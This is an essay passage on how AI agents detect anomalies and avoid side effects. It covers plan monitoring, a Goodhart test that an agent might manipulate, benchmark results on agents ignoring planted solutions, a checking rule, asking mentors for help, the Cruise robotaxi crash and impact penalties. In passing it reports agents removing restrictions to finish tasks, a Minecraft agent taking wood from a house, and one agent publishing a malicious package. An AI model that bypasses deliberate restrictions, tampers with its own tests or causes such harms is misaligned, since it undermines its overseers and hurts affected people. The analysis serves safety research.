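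The other definition treats an anomaly as a violated precondition or postcondition. A precondition must be true for an action to work, and a postcondition must be true if the action fully succeeded. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) describes SIADEX, a planning system that checks an action's preconditions against the real state before the action and its effects afterwards. This definition works well for the payment server because, however common timeouts are, the agent can't yet confirm the postcondition that Alex has received $200 once.

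But an agent that checks only listed conditions will miss most side effects, because they usually involve things nobody listed, which is the frame problem again. For example, an agent checking the postcondition of "delete the 50,000 oldest rows" would confirm that the right number of rows remain, but wouldn't notice that a billing system relied on the deleted ones.

Monitors can also detect faults too late. *ConditionNET* (2025) presents a robot monitor that learns the preconditions and effects of actions. During the main motion, the monitor has no defined expected state to check against, so it reports a fault only once the action's effect should have appeared. Such a monitor would not have helped stop the script that deleted 48,218 files in a single action.

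Conditions can also stop being true between steps. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2013) assumes that outside events can undo a precondition the agent has already established, and works out an interval of the plan during which each precondition is worth monitoring. In the database migration, the copies in the new database have to stay intact from when the agent makes them until it deletes the originals. If the agent verifies them only once, an hour before the deletion, most of that interval is unmonitored.

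The two definitions work best together, because conditions cover the consequences that somebody anticipated and probability may help the agent notice the rest.

### How robots monitored their plans

Both ideas are much older than language models. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes PLANEX1, a program that carried out plans for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It executed only the parts of a plan that the task still needed and repeated parts that had not worked. *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, which also covers work at the institute, explains that such monitoring is needed because the robot's software cannot fully model the outside world.

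The method relied on the triangle table, a format that Fikes, Hart and Nilsson introduced in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*. For each step, the table lists the facts on which the rest of the plan depends. After every action, the program finds the latest step whose listed facts all hold and continues from there. If someone has closed a door that the robot had opened, the robot goes back and opens it. If someone has already moved the box for it, the robot skips ahead. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) builds on this ability to skip ahead by computing in advance which changes would save work, so that the monitor checks for these changes as well as for failed preconditions.

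A robot that uses a triangle table can recover from an unexpected event without diagnosing the cause. If someone closes a door the robot has opened, the robot opens it again without considering why the person closed it, which is fine unless the reason matters.

An agent that uses goal-driven autonomy forms an expectation for the result of each action, detects discrepancies, generates possible explanations and, if necessary, adopts a new goal. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha built an early example, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), described in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*. Suppose a naval convoy is delivering equipment and an escort ship detects an unknown vessel. The convoy could turn back, or it could wait while the escort identifies the vessel. A triangle table for the delivery would not settle this, because the right choice depends on what the vessel is.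 More recently, *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) combines choosing goals and revising them after a discrepancy in one planning method.

These systems could compare expected and actual results mechanically because they had an explicit model of what each action does. Current language-model agents take on tasks for which nobody has written such a model. This makes them far more flexible, but nothing guarantees that they will make the comparison.

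### Success criteria that the agent did not plan for

A user could write down some expectations for the agent, but an agent that plans to satisfy a list of criteria may do so in a strange way. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimises for it. Jeremy Gillen's *Detect Goodhart and shut down* borrows a remedy from machine learning, where developers hold back part of their data during training and use it to test whether a model has learned something general.

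Gillen proposes describing a goal in many overlapping ways, then splitting the description into a target goal, which the agent plans for, and a validation goal, which tests the plan. For example, the target could be hot coffee on the user's desk within five minutes. The validation goal could include normal energy and water use in the building, no loud noises, an unchanged number of people in the house, and use of the kettle in the kitchen. If a plan made only for the coffee also meets these criteria, that is good evidence that the plan is ordinary. If it fails them, the goal needs rewriting. A comment under the post mentions a case where this might have helped, in which Claude was told to collect wood in Minecraft and took it from somebody's house.

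A capable planner that knows about the test could treat it as one more obstacle. Gillen therefore also sketches a goal that depends on a fact. Let g be the target goal, q the validation goal and h the statement that g is correctly specified. The agent's overall goal is

u = g if h is true, otherwise shut down.

The agent learns about h only by testing whether a plan optimised for g alone would also satisfy q. It should treat h like a fact about the past, which it can find out but not change. As a precaution, Gillen gives shutting down the higher value, so that if the agent manipulates the test, it will do so in favour of shutting down.

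One objection in the comments is that no principled line separates clever, unexpected solutions from exploited loopholes, so a test that blocks loopholes will also block clever solutions. Gillen replies that a loophole exploits a difference between the written goal and the real one, and that the test has no downside if it contains only things people really want. That seems right for "no loud noises" but less so for "use the kettle in the kitchen", which describes an expected method more than a wish.

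The other objection is that an agent that prefers one outcome of the test has a reason to influence it. Gillen compares the agent to a patient who hopes for a negative result but wouldn't tamper with a medical test, because the result determines what to do next. The critic responds that patients want the truth because it serves their real interests, and that nobody can assume it would serve an AI system's goals in the same way. Gillen replies that u is defined so that the truth about h is useful to the agent. This works only if developers can build the goal exactly as written, and Gillen concedes that specifying h inside an advanced system could be very difficult. The scheme also assumes that the agent can produce the plan for g without any hint that a test will follow.

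The simple version, without the special goal, could suit current agents. Its drawback is that an agent can't take care to meet a requirement it doesn't know about. Essential requirements, such as never deleting a customer record before copying it, therefore belong in the instructions. The list held back from the agent should contain requirements that any sensible plan would meet anyway.

### Surprises that agents see and ignore

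An agent has to look for information to notice that something is wrong, and agents tend to look early and then stop. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five models in a grid game where they collected keys and left through a door. The rules of movement could shift every 25 steps, hazards spread, and the agent could use energy to see further or reveal hidden cells. The stronger models did most of this looking in their first few steps and then mainly moved. No model won more than half of its games. Looking early is partly rational because the information helps with more of the later moves, but these agents mostly stopped looking even though the game kept changing.

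Other agents look and still don't react to what they find. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by planting the complete answer to a task where the agent would find it, a method they call solution injection. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the answer was a file named `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs in simulated apps, it was a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

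| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution | Success of gpt-oss-120b without and with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5%, 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9%, 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% | 40.5%, 43.1% |

The ranges cover three models. In AppWorld, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw the description in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%. This measure of use is generous, because it counts any command that refers to the solution, even one that only opens the file.

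Engländer and colleagues had another model read the reasoning that followed each ignored discovery, and it found no case in which the agent suspected a trap. On SWE-Bench, the agents almost never mentioned the file in their reasoning. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b didn't mention it in half of these runs, and in another 45% mentioned it but made no plan to look at it. In one AppWorld run, the agent listed "solution" among the available apps, then read the instructions for the phone app. The file's name also made little difference. When the name was an instruction to read the file first, agents opened it in only 7% of SWE-Bench runs.

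Three features of the set-up changed the results:

- **Tools.** Giving agents a dedicated file editor as well as a command line raised their success in most comparisons but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues write that removing the editor roughly doubles use. Across their four comparisons, the increase ranges from about 1.1 to 2.1 times.
- **Reasoning effort.** On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs at low effort, 28% at medium and 37% at high. In AppWorld, more reasoning made almost no difference.
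- **Prompts.** With a basic prompt, the same model used the solution in 23% of Terminal-Bench runs. An instruction to investigate all the files it found raised this to 37%. The 37% in the table therefore comes from an agent that had explicit orders to look.

A reminder at the point of discovery worked better still. When the researchers inserted a message there asking the agent to reflect on whether anything it had observed was relevant, use of the solution rose from 37% to 53%. When the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to find and run the file, it did so in 95% of runs, so it was clearly able to use the solution. Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident also found that a reminder works best immediately before the agent's next move.

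### Does ignoring help predict ignoring harm?

An agent that overlooks a planted solution might still react to a warning. The solution doesn't contradict the agent's plan, which may work without it, whereas an error message often blocks progress and is much harder to ignore. Agents may also avoid the solution because using it can resemble cheating, which developers discourage. Few agents gave a reason of this kind, though. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b explicitly preferred its own approach in about 5% of the runs where it ignored the solution.

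The experiment is therefore weak evidence about surprises that stop the agent, but much better evidence about those that let it continue, which include many dangerous ones. For example, an agent might find orders from this morning in a database that is supposedly out of use, and still be able to delete the database. Like the planted solution, the orders appear in the output but have nothing to do with the agent's next planned step.

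MIRAGE-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Its "unexpected transitions" are silent failures, such as the failed switch that sent Mark's password to Mike, and can come from a misplaced click, a technical fault or another person's interference. The benchmark also includes cases where feedback from the environment reports an earlier error. Of the 13 models in the results, 11 took mistaken actions more often after the silent failures than after the reported ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 39% of the silent cases and 25% of the reported ones. The comparison is rough, because the two sets contain different tasks and the model that graded them agreed with human graders only about three-quarters of the time.

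Zhang and colleagues also noticed that agents tend to presume success. An agent that can't see the button it needs may assume that the button exists and click it. The researchers suspect that training for conversation encourages this, because a plausible guess is often a good response when a chatbot is missing information.

### Recognising a problem without diagnosing it

The study behind the UTF-16 example separates noticing a problem from diagnosing it better than any other work here. Singh and colleagues built AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a system that finds an assumption a working strategy relies on and makes that assumption false.

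AGNI first has GPT-5.5 attempt a task eight times and keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and identifies the assumptions behind them, such as that a folder is writable or that a command behaves in the usual way. It proposes a change that breaks one of these assumptions and builds the altered environment without changing the instructions or grading. AGNI keeps the new task only if the original reference solution fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once in eight new attempts. A final review discards tasks where an agent succeeded without adapting or tried to cheat.

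The adaptation gap is the drop in success rate from the original tasks to the changed ones. On the first of three test sets, which has 140 pairs of tasks, average success across seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%.

| Model | Success on original tasks | Success on changed tasks | Adaptation gap (percentage points) | Changed-task runs that repeated a failed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 9.8% |
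| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 15.2% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 27.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 40.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 28.1% |

An agent's score on the original tasks is a poor predictor of how much its score drops on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by five points on the original tasks but lost to it by twelve on the changed ones. The average drops on the other two test sets were 26.0 and 16.5 points. These figures don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work, because AGNI selects changes that defeat the usual strategy.

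When Singh and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions saying what had changed, but not what to do about it, the models recovered 71.7% of the gap on average. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing what had changed. This result can't show whether the models had missed the change or had noticed it but misunderstood it, since the added sentence solves both problems.

A GPT-5.5 judge marked how far each run got. GPT-5.5 recognised that something was unexpected in 80.6% of runs, and Grok-4.20 did so in 80.0%. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of all runs and found a method that worked in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. GPT-5.5 therefore diagnosed nearly every problem it recognised, while Grok-4.20 diagnosed about two-thirds of those it recognised and often repeated the method that had just failed.

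The comparison is not quite fair to Grok-4.20, which ran with reasoning switched off while GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort. More reasoning narrowed GPT-5.4-mini's gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points, though it did not help Kimi-2.6 similarly. GPT-5.5 also built the tasks, had to be able to solve them, and judged the runs. Still, the equal recognition rates show that a model can be as good as another at noticing a problem and far worse at explaining it.

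Agents also seem more likely to succeed with a new method if they diagnose the problem first. Grok-4.20 completed the task 64% of the time when it changed its method after a diagnosis, compared with 20% when it did so without one. Some of this difference may be because problems that are easier to diagnose are also easier to solve.

In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by testing models with unreliable tools. Their benchmark has 1,106 tasks in which tools time out, rename their fields, lose part of a request, change the format of their answers or contradict each other. Every task can still be solved, but the best of twelve models solved only 51%. After the first failed call, models most often called the same tool again, and the models that did this most were no more reliably successful than the others. The value of a retry depends on the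 diagnosis, because repeating a call can get past a temporary fault but not a renamed field.

On a sample of 200 tasks, Tian and colleagues briefly explained the fault to agents that had failed. The explanation raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, recovering roughly 60% to 80% of what was lost to the faults. Ten more rounds of interaction without an explanation added only 3.5 to 11.5 points, so an agent that doesn't understand a fault gains little from extra time.

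Tian and colleagues also classified the failed runs. In 48.6% of them, labelled "ineffective continuation", the agent kept using tools intensively after an error and never recovered. In another 26.7%, it gave up early. The first figure deserves some caution because the researchers defined heavy tool use by cut-offs at the median, so a large share of runs would count as heavy however the agents behaved. The experiment with explanations is stronger evidence that agents continue without understanding what went wrong.

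An agent that might cause side effects needs to find out who set up an obstacle and why, as well as its technical cause. In one AGNI task, a launch command failed with the message "Operation not permitted", and the successful agent started the server without that command. In another, a setting stopped Python's package installer from searching for packages, and the successful agent removed the setting. Singh and colleagues rightly count both as recoveries, since the user wanted the job done and no instruction forbade these steps. But in a company, an administrator may have put such restrictions there on purpose. The PocketOS agent also found a way around an obstacle. An agent that can't find out who set up a restriction and why has a good reason to ask.

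### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that catches nearly every real anomaly can still be wrong most of the times it makes an agent stop. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, and 10 of them involve a real anomaly. Its detector catches 90% of real anomalies and misfires on 5% of normal steps. It then stops correctly 9 times and falsely about 50 times, since 5% of 990 is 49.5. The share of stops with a good reason is

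9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%.

Catching all ten anomalies would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 17%. Reducing the misfire rate on normal steps from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. Anomalies are so rare in this example that the share depends mostly on how often the detector misfires on normal steps.

How often anomalies occur matters just as much. If 100 of the 1,000 steps were anomalous, the same detector would be right in 67% of its stops. Benchmarks can therefore make agents look better at detecting problems than they are. Every changed task in AGNI and every faulty tool environment in the study by Tian and colleagues contains a real problem, so an agent that always suspected one would rarely be wrong. Neither study reports how often agents stop when nothing is wrong.

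A quick follow-up check can make an oversensitive detector useful. Suppose that after each alarm the agent makes one read-only call, such as counting the rows, and that this call dismisses 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones. About 5 false alarms and 8.6 real ones remain, so 63% of the longer stops are now for real problems. This works only if the call brings in new evidence, and thinking the situation over again, as Mythos 5 did, doesn't add any.

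## When stopping is worth its cost

An alarm that is wrong most of the time can still be worth acting on. Whether it is depends on how much time and resources a check takes, and how much worse things would get if the agent carried on with damage it didn't know about. Economists treat such choices as questions about the value of information. A check is worthwhile only if its result could change what the agent does next, and its value can't exceed the loss that change would prevent.

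### A rule for checking

Whether to check or resume depends on seven quantities. The table below gives illustrative values for the database migration after its connection dropped and for a trivial task, such as tidying the layout of a meeting note.

| Symbol | Meaning | Migration | Trivial task |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | Chance of hidden damage | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| d | Chance that a check finds the damage | 0.9 | 0.9 |
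| L | Loss if the agent carries on despite the damage | $50,000 | $20 |
| r | Cost of repair if the agent finds the damage now | $5,000 | $5 |
| c | Cost of the check | $2 | $2 |
| f | Chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| a | Cost of a false alarm | $100 | $100 |

An agent that resumes has an expected loss of qL. An agent that checks always pays c. If there is hidden damage, it also pays r when the check finds the damage and L when the check misses it. If there is no damage, it sometimes pays for a false alarm. Its expected cost is therefore

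c + q[d·r + (1 − d)·L] + (1 − q)·f·a

Checking is the better choice when this comes to less than qL. The check makes no difference to damage it misses, so that part cancels, and the agent should check if

q·d·(L − r) > c + (1 − q)·f·a

The left side is the average saving from a check, and the right side is its average cost. For the migration, the saving is 0.02 × 0.9 × $45,000 = $810 and the cost is $2 + 0.98 × 0.05 × $100 = $6.90, so the agent should check. For the trivial task, the saving is $0.27 and the cost is still $6.90, so the agent should carry on. With these costs and a 2% chance of damage, a check is worthwhile if it could save more than about $383.

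A check is worth this much only if its result depends on whether the damage happened. The migration agent that looked only in the new database found its 50,000 copies intact. It would have found them intact whether or not the deletion had run, so d was zero and the check was worth nothing.

### Irreversible damage, many copies and bad estimates

When an action can't be undone, the timing of a check matters more than anything else about it. Suppose the agent has already sent the second deletion and destroyed 50,000 records that had no copy anywhere. Repair is impossible, so r equals L and the left side of the rule is zero. A check now might prevent the next loss but can't reduce this one. The same check just before the deletion would be extremely valuable, because "repair" would then only mean not sending the command.

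Some damage becomes irreversible only later, such as when someone switches off an old database that still holds customer records. A problem that would have taken a few hours to fix can therefore become a total loss if it is found too late.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of the migration agent, one for each client. If their errors are independent, about 20 migrations go wrong and the company loses about $1 million. If all the copies share one fault, there is a 98% chance that nothing goes wrong and a 2% chance that all 1,000 migrations fail, at a cost of $50 million. The expected loss is $1 million either way, so the rule leads to the same decision. But shared errors are worse, because a company that can survive 20 failures may not survive 1,000, and a team that could repair 20 databases in a week couldn't repair 1,000 in that time.

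Running 1,000 copies of the agent also makes checking cheaper per copy, because one copy can check for all the others. For the trivial task, the saving rises from $0.27 to $270 while the cost stays at $6.90. The cost stays that low only if a false alarm stops just the copy that raised it. If it stops all 1,000, false alarms cost $4,900 on average, and the company would do better to have a second copy check the alarm before the rest are halted.

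The agent also has to estimate q, and may do so badly. When the stakes are high, a rough estimate is enough. In the migration, checking is worthwhile whenever q is above about 1 in 5,800, so an agent that mistakes a 2% chance for a 0.02% chance still checks. In the trivial task, q would have to exceed 38%. An estimate of zero is much more dangerous, because the agent then won't check however large the possible loss. Mythos 5's estimate was close to zero by the time it published its malicious package.

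*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut) summarises a test of 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models trained for chat, the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer didn't match how often it was right, and greater capability didn't improve the match. Correct answers still tended to have higher probabilities, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. A multiple-choice test can't establish whether the same holds for agents. If it does, an agent's estimates would be more useful for ranking situations by risk than as values of q, and a developer could set the threshold for checking from records of what went wrong.

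### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

The rule assumes that gains can make up for any loss. Most theories of machine learning make a similar assumption when they have an agent try everything, see what works, and improve. This approach fails in Plaut's "Heaven or Hell" problem, where an agent has two buttons, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to none forever. If the agent can learn only by pressing, it can't find out which is which until it is too late.

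Small risks also add up when a single catastrophe ends everything. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 steps has about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) accounts for this by scoring an agent on the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each of T steps. At every step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what they would do. The agent's regret is the mentor's score minus its own. A good agent's regret and the share of steps at which it asks should both approach zero as T grows.

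The paper first proves that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region does not help the agent find it in another. If there are far more regions than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a slight risk, but over so many steps a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

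The positive result needs several assumptions. The mentor's way of acting must belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where nothing is catastrophic. For some such classes, there must also be enough randomness in which situations arise. The most distinctive assumption is *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's advice for one situation remains nearly as safe in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, y) is the chance that action y avoids catastrophe there, then for some constant K

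|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ K·‖x − x′‖

The algorithm follows an ordinary learning method and occasionally asks the mentor a question at random to test what it has learned. It also asks whenever the present situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. The ordinary method keeps mistakes rare, and the questions about unfamiliar situations keep each mistake from being very dangerous.

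This guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If each situation is described by n numbers, then after T steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Over a million steps, the bounds are a regret of 0.01 and questions at 10% of steps when n = 1, and a regret of 0.52 and questions at 72% of steps when n = 10. An agent may do much better than these bounds, but a coding agent's situation takes far more than ten numbers to describe.

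Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward, in worlds where early actions affect which situations come later. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently. This matters because some earlier theories judged an agent only from the state it had reached, so an agent trapped in a terrible state would count as doing perfectly well if no action there was better than any other.

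*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses pessimism instead of the similarity that Plaut's work relies on. The agent holds many possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it learns. It takes the most probable models until they cover a share β of its total belief, say 95%, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It tends to ask the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than that worst-case reward, and it always asks when every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

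In the long run, this agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking falls to zero. Its safety guarantee concerns any event E that has never happened before. The agent will never be the first to cause E, with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

Here w is the probability the agent initially assigned to a world identical to the real one except that all reward ends once E happens. The two worlds look the same until E happens, so no evidence before then can rule out the bad one, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering it and avoids E. If w is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999.

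This guarantee is an attractive answer to the problem of the vase because nobody has to list E in advance. It would cover "deleting a customer record that exists nowhere else" if that had never happened before. But the agent has the same reason to avoid a harmless or useful event that is equally unprecedented. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's models include the true world, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of models. They give no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

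All these guarantees depend on the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for it at all. In the theory, the mentor also responds to the agent's actual situation, but a busy person usually responds to the agent's description of it. An agent that learns to match its mentor will also pick up the mentor's habits, so if the mentor always resumes after a dropped connection, the agent will too.

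The other weak point is recognising an unfamiliar situation. Plaut describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent had learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. They then let the agent hand over to a mentor. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random. Asking when the agent had no strongly preferred action did better, and so did asking with a fixed probability at every step, which makes a request likely if a level takes a long time. The fixed probability works because running to the wrong end of a level does no harm, so it would be a poor safeguard for an agent that is about to delete a database.

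If there is no mentor, the agent can abstain by following a fallback that is known to be safe, such as doing nothing. Plaut and Sarah Liaw studied an agent that receives zero reward whenever it abstains but could receive an arbitrarily large negative reward by acting in an unfamiliar situation. They assume a safe fallback exists, but in practice that is often the hardest part to provide.

### The Cruise collision

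An automated car in trouble usually pulls over as a fallback. On October 2, 2023, pulling over made a serious accident in San Francisco worse. Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, published the investigation it had commissioned from a law firm, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. At 1.83 seconds it started moving again to pull over, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before its final stop.

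The car detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. Its software made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but pulled into the outermost lane after a less serious side impact. It inferred where the car had been hit from its tracking of nearby objects just before the impact. At that point, the laser sensors that the collision system relied on were detecting only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so it drove on to find a better place to stop. Exponent found no hardware or software faults. As with the dropped connection, the agent was wrong about the state of the world even though everything worked as designed.

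The car eventually stopped because its wheels were turning at inconsistent speeds, though it still hadn't recognised that there was a person underneath. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet if it hadn't stopped. The car had moved because of the explanation it had already settled on, and an anomaly it couldn't explain was enough to make it stop.

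Engineers call the state the car was trying to reach a *minimal risk condition*. Despite the name, Koopman points out, the industry's definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimizes it. Cruise graded its malfunctioning cars by how well they could still drive. A car that had lost its automated driving entirely was to stop in its lane, while one with a milder fault was to pull over first. This grading didn't consider how the car's movement might harm someone nearby.

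Section 20001 of California's Vehicle Code requires a driver involved in an accident that injures someone else to stop immediately at the scene, even without knowing how bad the injury is or who was at fault. Police cited the Nissan's driver, who had fled, under this section. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

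Waiting for remote operators would have caused only a short delay. They connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. Koopman argues that a brief wait for them is justified after any detected collision, despite public pressure not to block the road, and suspects that this pressure influenced the design. San Francisco had criticised Cruise heavily for earlier cars that got stranded in traffic. A company sees the disruption from unnecessary stops every week, but it may drive millions of miles before a wrong decision to move causes harm. Cruise had driven five million miles before this first injury to a pedestrian.

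The error also affected the whole fleet. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, records that Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles that November because a car might pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary". Koopman criticises the company for keeping its other cars on the road after the crash, which its chief executive had called an extremely rare event. The rarity of such a crash on any one street is little reassurance if all 950 cars would make the same mistake in the same circumstances.

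Banning all movement after a collision would also be wrong, since a car might stop on a railway crossing. Staying put and moving both have consequences, and the car needed to locate the pedestrian before choosing.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies' published guidance on model behaviour covers both sides of this choice. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) lists "controlling side effects" among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, along with expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that agents working from incomplete instructions should fill in details autonomously "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks for a model that is exceptionally helpful but avoids unsafe actions.

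These phrases encourage caution but don't specify how much interruption a given reduction in risk is worth. An agent that asks before every file edit and one that asks only before deleting a database would both be following OpenAI's word "carefully". The decision rule can supply rough numbers for this tradeoff, but it can't make an agent think of them at the right moment. Anthropic's experiments with reminders suggest that getting an agent to do so is difficult after a thousand steps.

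### The case for carrying on

The best argument for resuming is that a half-finished job can be worse than either a finished one or one that never started. The check in the earlier example has an expected saving of $810. If the migration keeps the company's website offline at a cost of $100 a minute, the check is worth making only if it takes less than about eight minutes.

The risk of leaving a job half-finished is a good reason to plan where to stop. An agent can check before it takes the website down, or finish the current batch of copies and check before the deletion. It can also save its progress so that it doesn't have to start again after a pause. The risk is a much weaker reason to continue with a step that is in doubt, because in the migration, continuing can also leave the job half-finished.

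Another objection is that users stop reading the requests. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and the answer is nearly always yes, its user will soon approve without looking. Suppose the user properly reads only one request in ten. The chance that asking catches the damage then falls from 0.9 to 0.09, and the expected saving in the migration falls from $810 to $81. That may still justify asking, but for most smaller jobs the saving will be too small. Each unnecessary question also makes the user less likely to read the important one.

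Read-only checks avoid much of this problem because they don't need anyone's attention. They can also cost so little that stopping becomes worthwhile even for small jobs. If a check of the trivial task costs 10 cents and a false alarm costs $1, the total expected cost is about 15 cents, less than the 27 cents saved. An agent should therefore be much more willing to run a check than to ask someone. Asking makes most sense when a check can't settle the question, such as whether the agent has permission.

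Agents can also batch their questions, so that one interruption covers several decisions. This works if the agent has other work that doesn't depend on the answers. The migration agent could verify the copies in the new database while it waits to hear about the old one. It must not go ahead with a deletion while its question about that deletion is unanswered.

Even batched questions may overwhelm the people who have to answer them. If one person supervises 1,000 agents and each asks one question an hour, that person has 3.6 seconds per answer. Plaut concedes that asking for help may become impractical at some ratio of agents to supervisors. He replies that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision. But he expects commercial pressure to do so anyway, which is one reason he also studies agents that have to be cautious without help.

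One of those studies measured how much caution reduces helpfulness. Researchers ran 12 language models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks with software tools. In some runs, they told the agent it must quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A language model graded each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. On average, this instruction raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. A vaguer instruction, which said that the agent could quit, raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01.

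Taken literally, the stricter instruction would make an agent quit almost every task, because it can rarely rule out harm completely. The small loss of helpfulness suggests that the models interpreted the instruction less literally. Plaut notes that the experiment used only one benchmark and didn't test whether a general instruction to be careful would have worked as well. The loss of helpfulness could also be larger in ordinary work, where most tasks contain no danger and quitting one just leaves the job undone.

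## Impact measures: defining what counts as a side effect

The rule for checking requires an estimate of the loss L. A developer can estimate what 50,000 customer records are worth, but can't do the same for everything an agent might damage. An impact measure replaces these separate estimates with one score for how much the agent has changed the world.

### A penalty for changing the world

Krakovna and colleagues give the agent, at each time step t, a total reward of

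r(sₜ, aₜ) − β·d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The action leads to state sₜ₊₁, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state used for comparison. The deviation d measures how far sₜ₊₁ is from the baseline, and the weight β sets how much that deviation counts relative to the task reward.

Weighting the penalty against the task reward lets an agent break eggs for an omelette but not a vase in its path. Even a modest penalty makes a short detour round the vase worthwhile, while a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs. But the formula doesn't represent what the user authorised. An authorised deletion and an unauthorised one get the same penalty if they change the world equally, so only the task reward can favour one over the other.

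### Counting lost options

A simple way to measure the deviation is to ask how easily the agent could get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γᵣ^N]

N is the number of steps from x to y when the agent follows a policy π, E is the average over chance outcomes, and the maximum picks the best policy. The discount γᵣ makes distant states count for less. At 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73. If γᵣ is 1, reachability is undiscounted, and R is the chance of ever reaching y.

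A penalty of 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ) discourages irreversible actions, but it reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. An agent that has broken one vase can then break another 99 for free. Relative reachability avoids this by counting how many states the agent has lost:

d_RR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

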